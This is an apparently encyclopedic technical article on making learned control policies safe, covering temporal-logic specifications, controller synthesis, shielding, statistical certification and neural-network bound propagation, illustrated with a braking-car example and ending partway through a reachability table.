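# Safe control with learned policies: correct-by-construction design and human-interpretable wrappers

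## The two design philosophies and the terms they use

Safe control with learned policies is a field between control engineering and computer science. To engineers, control means steering a physical or software process. The field deals with aircraft, cars, robots, power systems and other machines whose control programs are learned from data, in settings where a wrong command can hurt people or destroy equipment. Training often produces a better control program than engineers write by hand, but the result is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the machine will do next.

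Engineers have responded in two main ways. Some try to prove mathematically that the machine will meet a stated requirement. Others write the decisions in a form people can read, such as a decision tree or a short program, so that someone who knows the machine can spot and correct mistakes.

### Controllers, states and policies

A controller repeatedly reads the state of the system it steers, called the *plant*, and chooses an action, such as a turn of the rudder. The state is the set of quantities that determine what can happen next, such as position and speed, and it changes as the plant responds to the action. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write this response as $x^+ = F(x, u)$, where $x$ is the current state, $u$ is the control input and $x^+$ is the next state. The function $F$ is the *model*, a mathematical description of how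 the machine and its surroundings respond to actions. The *policy* is the function the controller uses to pick an action for each state. Engineers can write a policy by hand as a table, a formula or a program. A *learned policy* is produced by training.

Take a car driving toward a fixed obstacle along a road marked off in cells. Its state is a pair of numbers: the gap to the obstacle, from 1 to 12 cells, and the speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step. That makes 12 × 4 = 48 states. At each step the controller changes the speed by +1, 0 or −1, though never below 0 or above 3, and then the car moves forward by the new speed. With $g$ for the gap, $v$ for the speed and $a$ for the action, the whole model is

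$$v^+ = \min(3, \max(0, v + a)), \qquad g^+ = g - v^+$$

and a gap of 0 or less is a collision. From a gap of 6 at speed 2, for example, braking takes the car to a gap of 5 at speed 1, while accelerating takes it to a gap of 3 at speed 3.

A policy for this car is a table with 48 entries, one for each state. Braking changes nothing at speed 0 and accelerating changes nothing at speed 3, so 24 of the states have two distinct actions and the other 24 have three. That gives $2^{24} \times 3^{24}$ possible policies, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸. This is too many to try one by one even for a toy example, and a real car has far more than 48 states.

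### How a machine learns a policy

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. In the standard setup, described in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a learning program called the agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation of the new state and a reward, a number that scores the action. Over many rounds, the agent shifts toward the policy with the highest expected total reward. For the braking car, a designer might reward distance covered and subtract a large penalty for a collision.

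To learn what its actions do, the agent has to try some whose results are uncertain, and on a real machine some of those will be dangerous. Penalties help but don't guarantee safety. Könighofer and colleagues point out that even a trained agent that takes only the actions it rates best may take an unsafe one.

The usual mathematical setting is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each possible next state for every state and action, and a reward for each move. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate it with a delivery drone flying over a grid of city blocks in a southwest wind. If the drone heads north from a certain cell, it reaches the cell to the north with probability $p$, and with probability $1 - p$ the wind carries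 it diagonally into a building. The braking car is also a Markov decision process, one in which every probability is 0 or 1.

A table of actions stops being practical once the state includes, say, a camera image. A neural network is used instead. It takes in numbers describing the state and outputs an action, and training adjusts its internal numbers until the actions earn high rewards. This can work extremely well. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, reported that an autonomous drone won a major race against three former human world champions. The drone ran MonoRace, a system from Delft University of Technology. 张 (2026) reported in *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*, published in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that conventional drone software passes a flight plan through several stages before it reaches the motors, whereas in MonoRace one small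 network commands the motors directly, 500 times a second, while the drone flies at up to 100 kilometres an hour.

Anyone with the file for such a network can print out every number in it, but no particular number stands for "brake when close". The behaviour comes from all the numbers together, and good test results don't show why the network does well. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives an example from Pong, the early video game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth. The game's built-in opponent always follows the ball, so an agent can learn to place its paddle by the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. Its scores look fine as long as the opponent keeps behaving that way. Finding this fault in such an old and familiar test game suggests that a similar one could easily go unnoticed in a controller for something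 less well studied.

### What trust rests on

The first philosophy bases trust in a controller on a proof about a model. The proof needs a *specification*, a requirement written in a formal language so that a computer can check whether behaviour meets it. For the car, the specification could be that the gap is always greater than 0. The proof would then show that no sequence of events the model allows can break this requirement. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways to obtain this guarantee. In synthesis, a procedure generates the controller from the specification. The resulting controller is *correct by construction*, meaning it meets the specification on the model and needs no separate proof afterwards. In verification, the controller already exists, perhaps as a trained network, and the engineer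 tries to prove that it meets the specification.

Either way, the proof has to cover more than the next step. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It satisfies the requirement at that instant because it has not hit anything, but no action can prevent a crash. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the requirement now from the *safe set*, the states from which some choice of actions keeps the machine out of danger forever. A controller that reacts only to violations reacts too late, so safe control means staying inside the safe set.

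A third method leaves the learned policy as it is and surrounds it with a *shield*, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the system runs. The readable rules and trees of the other philosophy can also surround a policy, but shielding belongs with proof because the shield is computed in advance from the safety part of the specification and a simplified model of the environment, as Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) do in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The guarantee doesn't depend on anyone understanding the policy or the shield, and *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the policy as a black box.

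A proof can cover a system that contains an unverified part. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They can still run the fast one if a small verified component prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items and checks that its output is in order. If the output is late or fails the check, the slow program sorts the items instead. The system therefore sorts correctly whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that a human could take the fast program's place. Control is harder because there may be no way to tell whether a single command is correct, so Sha checks only whether the machine would still be recoverable after carrying it out.

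The weak point of all these methods is the model. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield cannot guard against a safety-relevant factor that the model leaves out. Hobbs and colleagues likewise warn that no guarantee protects against significant differences between the real system and the equations that describe it. The model in the braking example assumes that braking always reduces the car's speed by exactly one cell per step. On ice it may not, and then the proof would still be valid for the model but would not apply to the real car.

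The second philosophy bases trust in a controller on a person's ability to read and correct it. It uses an *interpretable wrapper*, a human-readable tree, program or set of rules that reproduces a learned policy or decides when that policy may act. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) show a three-line program, found by their method, that controls the accelerator of a simulated racing car. It uses two of the 29 available sensors. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line of the track, as the simulator measures position, the program adjusts the accelerator to bring the engine-speed reading toward 0.44; otherwise it aims for 0.40. The rest is a standard formula that turns the distance from the target into a command. An engineer can understand this within a few minutes and ask why the threshold is so narrow, or whether the program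 should use any of the other 27 sensors. The programs drove less well than the neural networks that guided the search for them.

A person reading a policy can also catch problems that no specification mentions. If the model of Pong includes the usual opponent, which always follows the ball, a proof that the agent never misses might well succeed, because in that model watching the opponent's paddle is enough. Someone reading a decision tree that tests the opponent's paddle but never the ball would see at once that something was wrong.

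This only works if people can follow what they are reading. *Simulatability* is how easily a person can work out by hand what a policy will do, and printing a policy as a tree does not ensure it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes the large trees that an earlier method produces because, although a computer can always list the tests that led to an action, a human cannot do the computation for a deep tree unaided. Readability therefore varies between trees, and one with hundreds of branches may be little easier to follow than the network.

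It also matters whether the readable object is the controller or a copy of it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 54 works that train a readable policy directly and 34 that train one to imitate an opaque policy, a process known as *distillation*. The copy can replace the opaque policy and drive the car itself, but if the opaque policy keeps driving, the copy is only a description of it and may be wrong in exactly the states that matter.

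The two philosophies overlap. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, distil networks into decision trees, which people can read, but their stated reason for choosing trees is that a computer can verify them efficiently. Verma and colleagues likewise count easier verification among the benefits of their programs. The same tree can thus serve both approaches. They differ in whether an assessor approves the machine because the proof holds and its model is adequate, or because a competent person has understood the controller and found nothing wrong with it.

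### Where the ideas came from

The idea of computing a system from its requirement goes back to the logician Alonzo Church, who posed it in 1957 as a problem about circuits. *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (Drucker and Rabinovich, 2025) quotes a version in which the task is to take a requirement stated in logic and find a circuit that satisfies it, or else determine that there is none. Büchi and Landweber later solved the problem for circuits with finite memory by turning the requirement into a game between the circuit and whatever supplies its inputs. A winning strategy for the circuit amounts to a design for it. The practice of guarding an untrusted controller with a trusted one grew out of industrial computing. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe factories and defence systems stuck with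 outdated computers because one faulty upgrade could halt everything. Their Simplex architecture let engineers install new software on a running system, which continued to operate safely despite errors in that software. It also separated safety requirements from performance requirements such as response time. Sha restated the principle in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The work on reinforcement learning came much later. Alshiekh and colleagues released their shielding paper in August 2017 and presented it at a conference in 2018. They adopted an idea that Bloem and others had proposed for systems without learning. The racing programs of Verma and colleagues and the decision trees of Bastani and colleagues both followed in the spring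 of 2018.

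## Writing the requirement and computing a controller from it

Before a computer can generate a correct-by-construction controller, a designer has to write a requirement such as "the car must never hit the obstacle" as a formula. Most designers use linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for describing how a system behaves over time.

### From a sentence to a formula

An LTL formula describes a *run*, the whole sequence of states a machine passes through. Its smallest parts are statements that are true or false in a single state, such as "the gap is at least 1". Designers combine these with "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "implies" (⇒), and with four operators that refer to time, which Manganaris and colleagues define as follows:

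- ○p ("next"): p is true at the next step.
- ◇p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later step.
- □p ("always"): p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q ("until"): q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every step before that.

For the braking car, with gap $g$ and speed $v$, the requirement never to collide becomes $\Box(g \geq 1)$. This is a *safety* requirement, meaning that something bad must never happen. The exact test, which Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) give in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, is that every violation of the formula occurs within a finite number of steps and cannot be undone by anything that happens later.

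A car that stands still forever satisfies $\Box(g \geq 1)$, so the designer also needs a *liveness* requirement, which states that something good must eventually happen. For the car, it could be $\Diamond(g = 1 \wedge v = 0)$, meaning that the car eventually parks one cell from the obstacle. Someone watching the car can catch a safety violation when it happens, but can't tell a liveness violation from a long delay, because a car that hasn't parked after an hour may still do so later.

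Operators can nest, and their order matters. □◇p means that p comes true again and again without end, while ◇□p means that p eventually becomes true and stays true. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot with the formula

$$\Box\Diamond O_1 \wedge \Box\Diamond O_2 \wedge \Box(C_{busy} \Rightarrow \neg C) \wedge \Diamond B$$

The robot must keep returning to both offices, must never be in the conference room while the room is busy, and must visit the break room at least once. Only the conference room rule is a safety requirement.

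Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to quantities that vary continuously. Each basic statement compares a number with a threshold, and each time operator applies over a time interval. If $d$ is a distance in metres, $\Box_{[0,10]}(d \geq 2)$ requires the distance to stay at least 2 metres for the next 10 seconds. STL also has a score called *robustness*, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates the formula. For this formula, it is the smallest value of $d - 2$ over the ten seconds, so a run whose closest approach is 2.5 metres scores 0.5 and one that comes within 1.2 metres scores −0.8. A learning program can try to increase this score, whereas a result of only "true" or "false" gives it little information about how to improve.

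Real requirements take more effort to translate. Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues (2016), in *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control*, started from the ISO standard for adaptive cruise control, the driver aid that holds a set speed on an open road and a following distance behind another car. The standard measures that distance as a time headway, the distance to the lead car divided by one's own speed. Nilsson and colleagues reduced the requirements to

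$$\Box S_U \wedge \Box\bigwedge_{i=1}^{2}\Big((M_i \Rightarrow S_i) \wedge (\Box M_i \Rightarrow \Diamond\Box G_i)\Big)$$

$S_U$ is the condition that engine and brake force stay within comfortable limits. $M_1$ is the mode for holding a speed, and $M_2$ is the mode for following a car. In each mode $M_i$, the car must always be in the safe region $S_i$. For following, this means a headway of at least 1 second in the example. If the car stays in one mode forever, it must also eventually reach the target region $G_i$ and stay there.

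Writing this down showed that to "maintain" a speed could mean either not exceeding it or staying close to it, and the two readings produced different controllers. The formula also doesn't require the car to reach its target if it switches between modes forever, because the standard has no rule for that case.

### Synthesis as a game

Synthesis tools use the name *environment* for all the events the controller doesn't determine, such as a lead car braking or the wind changing. They treat the environment as the opponent in a game like Büchi and Landweber's, because a guarantee has to hold even in the worst case. In each turn, the environment sets the inputs and the controller responds. A strategy for the controller is *winning* if every run it can produce satisfies the formula, and a specification is *realizable* if a winning strategy exists.

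For a safety requirement the method is simple. The tool starts with every state that meets the requirement at this moment. It removes each state from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this until nothing changes. With $K$ for the states that meet the requirement now, the calculation is

$$X_0 = K, \qquad X_{k+1} = K \cap \mathrm{Pre}(X_k)$$

where $\mathrm{Pre}(X)$ contains the states with at least one action that leads into $X$ whatever the environment does. The sets can only shrink, so with finitely many states the calculation must stop, and it stops at the safe set.

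For the braking car, $K$ is all 48 states with a gap of at least 1. The table gives the smallest gap still in the set at each speed.

| | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 48 |
| Round 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 45 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 44 |
| Round 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 44 |

The first round removes a gap of 2 at speed 3, because even if the car brakes, it moves forward 2 cells and the gap becomes 0. It also removes a gap of 1 at speed 2 or 3 for the same reason. The second round removes a gap of 3 at speed 3, because braking from there leads to a gap of 1 at speed 2, which is not yet a collision but was removed in the first round. The third round removes nothing.

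The safe set also provides a controller, which permits every action that leads from the current state to another safe state. At a gap of 6 and speed 2, the controller permits braking and holding speed, but it forbids accelerating because that would lead to a gap of 3 at speed 3, which is outside the safe set. At a gap of 4 and speed 3, it permits only braking.

For the parking requirement, the tool starts with the goal state, "gap 1, speed 0", and repeatedly adds the states from which the car can reach the current set in one step. It first adds a gap of 1 at speed 1, then a gap of 2 at speeds 0, 1 and 2. The set grows until it contains all 44 safe states, so the car can park from any of them without leaving the safe set.

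So far the car has had no opponent. Now suppose the road is icy and, each time the car brakes, the environment determines whether the speed drops or stays the same. If the brakes can fail any number of times, a moving car is unsafe at every gap, so the safe set shrinks to the 12 states in which the car is already stopped.

### How the work grows

Larger problems are much harder than this one. In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that synthesis from an arbitrary LTL formula is *2-EXPTIME-complete*, so in the worst case the computing time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. For example, $2^{2^n}$ rises from 256 at $n = 3$ to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ at $n = 6$.

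Many designers therefore restrict themselves to a part of LTL called Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as an implication from assumptions about the environment (marked $e$) to guarantees by the system (marked $s$):

$$\Big(\theta^e \wedge \Box\rho^e \wedge \bigwedge_i \Box\Diamond J_i^e\Big) \rightarrow \Big(\theta^s \wedge \Box\rho^s \wedge \bigwedge_i \Box\Diamond J_i^s\Big)$$

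Here $\theta$ stands for the starting conditions, $\rho$ for rules that every step obeys, and each $J$ for a condition that must keep coming true. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) states that the complexity of GR(1) synthesis is polynomial in the size of the state space. That is a great improvement, but the state space doubles with every yes-or-no variable the designer adds. Twenty variables give about a million states, and forty give about 10¹². *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) notes that GR(1) synthesis is still exponential in the size of the specification.

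These are worst cases, and language models can now avoid many of them by guessing a solution. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a language model reads the specification and writes either a circuit or a counter-strategy showing that no circuit can work. A *model checker*, a program that exhaustively checks a design against a formula, then either proves the answer correct or returns a run that violates the formula, in which case the language model tries again. On 1,586 problems from the annual synthesis competition, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of corrections, compared with 1,297 for the best dedicated tool. The guarantee is as strong as before because it comes from the model checker. These problems involve digital circuits, though, and a controller for a car or an aircraft must also account for physics.

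### Machines with continuous states

A real car's speed can take any value in a range, so the tool cannot go through every state. One remedy is *gridding*, in which the designer divides each variable's range into small steps and treats each resulting cell as one state. The same action may take different real states in a cell to different next cells, so the tool lets the environment choose among those cells. A controller that wins on the grid then also works on the continuous model, provided the designer shrinks the safe and target regions slightly to allow for the rounding.

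The number of cells is the obstacle. With 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells, three give a million, and eight give 10¹⁶. At one byte per cell, the table for eight variables would take up 10 million gigabytes before the tool began removing states.

This already matters for the cruise controller, for which Nilsson and colleagues used only three variables: the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the lead car's speed. A step of 0.5 for each gave about 1.2 million grid points. Building the grid model took 70 hours on a desktop computer. The safety calculation then took 5 minutes, and the calculation for eventually reaching the target took another 18 hours. The team also tried a method without a grid, which represents whole regions of states by linear inequalities and removes unsafe regions geometrically. It finished in 1 minute and 50 seconds. However, it needs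 a linear approximation of the car's dynamics, handles irregularly shaped regions poorly and, unlike the calculation on a finite grid, is not guaranteed to stop in general.

Both controllers met the requirements in CarSim, a commercial vehicle simulator whose car has more than 30 continuous state variables, although the design model had only three. The team also ran them on a radio-controlled car at 100 decisions per second. These results are decent evidence that a simple model can be good enough for following another car, but laboratory tests on a radio-controlled car are very different from motorway driving. Nilsson and colleagues left out sensor noise and measurement delays, and they point out that small violations can occur between decisions.

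Other researchers avoid computing the safe set over a grid. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) starts from a proposed set and proves by logic that some control input always keeps the machine inside it, again with cruise control as an example. In *Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), Delgrange, Avni and colleagues train a warehouse robot with a separate neural network policy to cross each room safely and leave by a chosen exit. They then use synthesis only on the map of rooms, to choose which policy to run where. The designer needs this map but doesn't have to model every forklift. However, the overall guarantee depends on a learned, simplified model of each room.

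### Sampling in place of proof

A designer who has only a simulator of a machine can still test a policy on a large random sample and calculate how much confidence the result justifies. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) uses this idea to synthesize a policy. Its method starts with a small set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. An evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a neural network and moves toward the changes that score best, searches for a policy that breaks no safety rule in any of them. The method then samples new scenarios. If the policy fails any of these, the method adds the failed ones to the set and resumes training. It stops and issues a certificate when a long enough series of samples turns up no failure.

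In Curcio and colleagues' experiments, the certificate guarantees with at least 99% confidence that the probability of a random scenario leading to a violation is at most 1%. If the true failure rate were above 1%, the chance of $N$ clean runs in a row would be less than $0.99^N$, which drops below 1% at $N = 459$. They report that their policies passed well over 1,000 in a row.

Of 25 published policies that others had trained in the usual way for four simulated walking robots, 19 failed the same test. The new method produced a passing policy for every task, including six with a speed limit that conflicts with the reward for going fast. The method also guaranteed a minimum reward. On the humanoid robot, that minimum was 12,240, higher than the best average the team found for ordinary reinforcement learning (11,888). On the four-legged "Ant", it was 6,505, lower than the best competitor's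 10,133.

The method needed a lot of computation. The humanoid controller took about 17 hours to compute on up to 1,000 processors, or about 10,911 hours on one, while the standard methods need 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics card. Curcio and colleagues worked only in simulation, but *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) and *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) have since adopted the approach for robots.

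This certificate is not equivalent to the safe-set calculation. The *SMC-ES* paper claims at one point that its humanoid never falls, whatever state it starts in, but the certificate allows a fall in one scenario out of 100. That rate could be acceptable for a warehouse robot but would be far too high for an airliner. The 1% also applies only to the designer's own distribution of scenarios, so it doesn't account for rare disturbances that the simulator never generates.

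### Requirements that no controller can meet

Synthesis sometimes fails because no controller can meet all the designer's requirements. The icy car, for example, can satisfy the safety requirement by never moving, but then it can't satisfy the parking requirement. Nilsson and colleagues had the same problem with cars on the road. If a slow car may cut in directly in front of a fast one, no controller can prevent a crash, so they had to assume that cars cut in only at distances and speeds that still let the controller prevent one.

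If a tool reports only "unrealizable", the designer has to guess the cause. Rodríguez and colleagues look for a short sequence of environment moves that defeats every possible response. In their example, the environment picks a whole number $x$ at each step and the controller picks a whole number $y$. If $x$ is below 2, the next $y$ must be greater than 1. If $x$ is 2 or more, the present $y$ must be less than $x$. The controller can satisfy either rule alone, but if the environment picks 1 and then 2, the controller needs a whole number greater than 1 and less than 2. To find such sequences, the method writes out copies of the formula for a fixed number of steps and uses a solver to find environment moves for which no controller responses satisfy it. A sequence like "1, then 2" is much easier for designers to read than a full strategy for the environment.

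Other tools go on to repair the specification. Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because it could cause an explosion. The specification is realizable only because it assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the original guarantees no longer apply. The researchers' system monitors the assumptions during operation. When one fails, a learning program weakens the assumptions just enough to fit what has happened. A synthesis tool then checks whether any controller can satisfy the revised specification, and if none can, the program weakens the guarantees too.

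Suppose the braking car's specification assumes that the brakes always work, but one day they fail once. Weakening the assumption to "the brakes fail at most once" raises the smallest safe gaps to 1, 2, 4 and 7 for speeds 0 to 3, which leaves 38 safe states while a failure is still possible. But no controller can guarantee parking one cell from the obstacle if the car starts further away, because the car would have to roll into the last cell while the brakes could still fail. The repair therefore has to relax the goal as well, for instance to parking within two cells, which a controller can achieve from all 38 states.

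Nobody would object to parking one cell further back. The mine pump is more troubling because when high water and methane occur together, one of the two guarantees must be relaxed, which means accepting either a flood or a possible explosion. An engineer can read the repaired specification to see which requirement the program relaxed, but it still seems better to make that decision before the mine opens.

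### Specifications that miss their purpose

A realizable specification can still yield a useless controller. GR(1) guarantees apply only while the assumptions hold, so a controller can satisfy the specification without reaching its goals by making an assumption false. Suppose the car must eventually park, on the assumption that its brakes work again and again. A controller that never brakes makes this assumption false, so the specification allows the car to stand still forever as long as it avoids collisions.

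Conner and colleagues test for this by replacing the controller's goal with an impossible one and running synthesis again. If the controller can still win, it can only be winning by violating the assumptions. A second program checks the finished controller for dead ends and for loops from which it can never reach the goal. The team generated controllers for several tasks, including quadcopter flight, using two ways of describing how the robot retries a failed action. One of them, in a version that tracks unfinished actions, sometimes produced controllers that were formally correct but entered loops with no way to the goal. Only the second check would have kept the team from loading these controllers onto a robot.

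Assumptions can also be wrong in degree. Nilsson and colleagues first assumed that the lead car never brakes harder than 0.97 metres per second squared. When they allowed braking of up to 3, along with stronger acceleration and a higher top speed, the safe set became visibly smaller. The smaller set excludes some situations that the original controller accepts, but the original controller's safety proof stops applying once the lead car brakes harder than 0.97.

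People also misread the formulas themselves. For example, the correct translation of "whenever a pedestrian appears, the car eventually stops" is □(p ⇒ ◇s). A designer who leaves out the □ gets p ⇒ ◇s, which concerns only the first instant of the run and allows the car to ignore every later pedestrian. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) studied such errors over two years with three written surveys and a round in which people talked through their reasoning. Translating English into LTL, as designers must, caused the most errors. Researchers in formal methods and robotics made errors similar to students'.

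Software can find some of these errors before synthesis begins. Rozier, in *Specification*, a paper from 2016, describes four kinds of check:

- *Satisfiability*: can any run at all satisfy the formula, and can any run violate it? If every run satisfies it, the formula is no constraint.
- *Vacuity*: does every part of the formula matter? □(p ⇒ ◇s) is trivially true of a model in which no pedestrian ever appears.
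- *Realizability*: does a controller exist that satisfies all the requirements together?
- *Coverage*: is there behaviour of the system that no requirement mentions?

None of these can show whether the formula matches what the designer meant. Someone has to read it and decide, and later experiments on people validating specifications suggest that this may not work well.

### The labour of specification and the effect of AI

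Writing the inputs usually takes much longer than running the tools. A team including Rozier spent over 100 person-hours preparing the formulas and the model for an automated air traffic control system, while the checking took under 10 hours of computer time. A follow-on study of a more complex version needed over 1,000 person-hours to prepare 1,620 checks that averaged about 5 minutes each. Both studies checked a given design. Synthesis would save the work of writing that design but would still need the formulas.

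Rozier reports that NASA engineers designed some critical systems without ever writing what a specialist would call formal requirements, and wrote them for others only at the testing stage. Omitting or delaying requirements is expensive. Rozier cites an estimate that 70% of faults enter during early design but engineers find only 3.5% at that stage, and that removing a fault in the final phases costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as removing it early.

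Proofs used to take at least as much work. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took eleven person-years. AI has quickly reduced that work. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that AI coding agents, working in parallel, moved the verified C compiler CompCert and its proofs from one proof language to another in six weeks. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), agents turned a proof from a research paper into 1,938 lines that a computer could check, for $139 of model use. In both cases the agents had a human proof to follow, so the comparison with seL4 isn't quite fair, but the work has clearly decreased.

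A machine can easily check a proof, but *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) explains that a checked proof establishes correctness only relative to the formal specification and its assumptions. *CompCert4Lean* warns that an agent can mistranslate a theorem and prove the wrong one, which the proof checker will accept. The human review in *Just Type It in Isabelle!* therefore focused on comparing definitions and theorem statements with the original paper, since the computer could check the proofs.

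AI also writes specifications. According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), large language models are now the most common way to translate English into temporal logic. *Natural Synthesis* describes 57 difficult specifications in English and tests whether Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can turn the descriptions back into formulas. Averaged over three runs, about 13 results still had syntax errors after three attempts. Software proved about 9 equivalent to the original and about 9 different from it, and ran out of time on the other 26. About half of the formulas that the software could compare therefore matched the original.

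That figure probably makes the model look worse than it was, because some of the "different" formulas may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous description. When the model designed a circuit from its own formula, 30 of the 57 circuits satisfied the original specification, and when it worked directly from the English, about 32 did. The best conventional tools solved 19 of the 57, even when they started from the correct formulas.

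Results on open-ended engineering tasks are less encouraging. *Specification Engineering*, a report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues on a September 2025 seminar, includes a study by Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed. People and AI agents both worked from a loose brief for search-and-rescue drones toward formal specifications. The agents' documents were well formed, but the agents settled details too early, lost track of context and let the meanings of terms change. Castillo-Effen called the results "specifictions" and concluded that engineers can't yet leave this work to agents without human oversight. The findings were preliminary, and models have improved a great deal since.

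Another approach is to learn the specification from recorded behaviour. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* does this from example runs, which someone must first label as good or bad. Its program found a formula for all 60 benchmarks tested.

Better models will make fewer translation errors, but writing a requirement also involves deciding what it should mean. An AI system can list the two readings of "maintain" in the cruise control standard and even synthesize a controller for each, which would save days of work, but someone responsible for the car still has to choose one.

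## Training a neural network controller and proving it safe

Synthesis works only on models that are small or simple enough to search. For a more complicated machine, an engineer can train a neural network first and then try to prove that it is safe. An *open-loop* proof shows that the network's output stays within bounds for every input in some range. A *closed-loop* proof shows that the machine stays safe over successive steps while the network steers it. Passengers' safety depends on the closed-loop property, but open-loop properties are much easier to prove, and most verification tools address only those.

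### Bounding what a network can output

Suppose a car's controller sets its speed directly. The input is the gap $g$ to an obstacle in metres, which can now be any number, and the output is the approach speed $v$ in metres per second. The network has two neurons. Each computes a simple sum and replaces a negative result with 0, an operation that engineers call a ReLU:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, g-1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, g-2), \qquad v = h_1 - h_2$$

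The car stands still at gaps up to 1 metre, goes faster as the gap grows from 1 to 2 metres, and drives at 1 metre per second beyond that. An engineer wants to prove that $v$ doesn't exceed 1.2 for any gap from 0 to 4 metres. Testing can't prove this, because there are infinitely many gaps.

*Bound propagation* passes the whole range of inputs through the network at once. The simplest version tracks a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. For gaps from 0 to 4, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 3 and $h_2$ between 0 and 2, so $v$ is at most 3 − 0 = 3. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it combines the highest $h_1$, which occurs at a gap of 4, with the lowest $h_2$, which occurs only at gaps up to 2.

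Better tools use straight lines to keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. Over this range $h_1$ never rises above $\frac{3}{4}g$, and $h_2$ never falls below $s(g-2)$ for any slope $s$ from 0 to 1. Therefore

$$v \le \tfrac{3}{4}g - s(g-2)$$

The right-hand side is a straight line, so its highest value is at one end of the range, either $2s$ at a gap of 0 or $3 - 2s$ at a gap of 4. A slope of 1 gives a bound of 2, and the best slope, ¾, gives 1.5. α,β-CROWN, which won the contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), adjusts such slopes automatically.

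A bound of 1.5 still doesn't prove that $v$ stays below 1.2, so the tool uses *branch-and-bound*, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each separately. Here it splits at a gap of 2, where the second neuron switches on. For gaps from 0 to 2, $h_2$ is 0 and $h_1$ is at most 1, so $v$ is at most 1. For gaps from 2 to 4, both neurons are on, and $v = (g-1) - (g-2) = 1$. In both cases $v$ stays below 1.2, which completes the proof. If the engineer had set a limit of 0.9, the search would have found a counterexample, such as a gap of 3.

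Once a tool fixes every ReLU as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, so the search must end. But $n$ neurons can have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Tight bounds help because they settle most cases before the tool splits many neurons.

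### Following the machine through time

A closed-loop proof also needs a model of the car's motion. If the controller sets the speed $v$ once per second, the next gap is $g^+ = g - v$. For any gap $g$ between 1 and 2, the controller sets $v = g - 1$, so the next gap is exactly 1, where the car stops.

*Reachability analysis* tries to establish this for all starting gaps at once. It computes a set that contains every state the machine could be in after one step, then uses that set to start the next step. If the tool records only separate ranges, such as a gap from 1 to 2 and a speed from 0 to 1, it loses the connection between gap and speed and has to allow for the fastest speed at the smallest gap.

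| Step | True gap | Computed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 to 2 |

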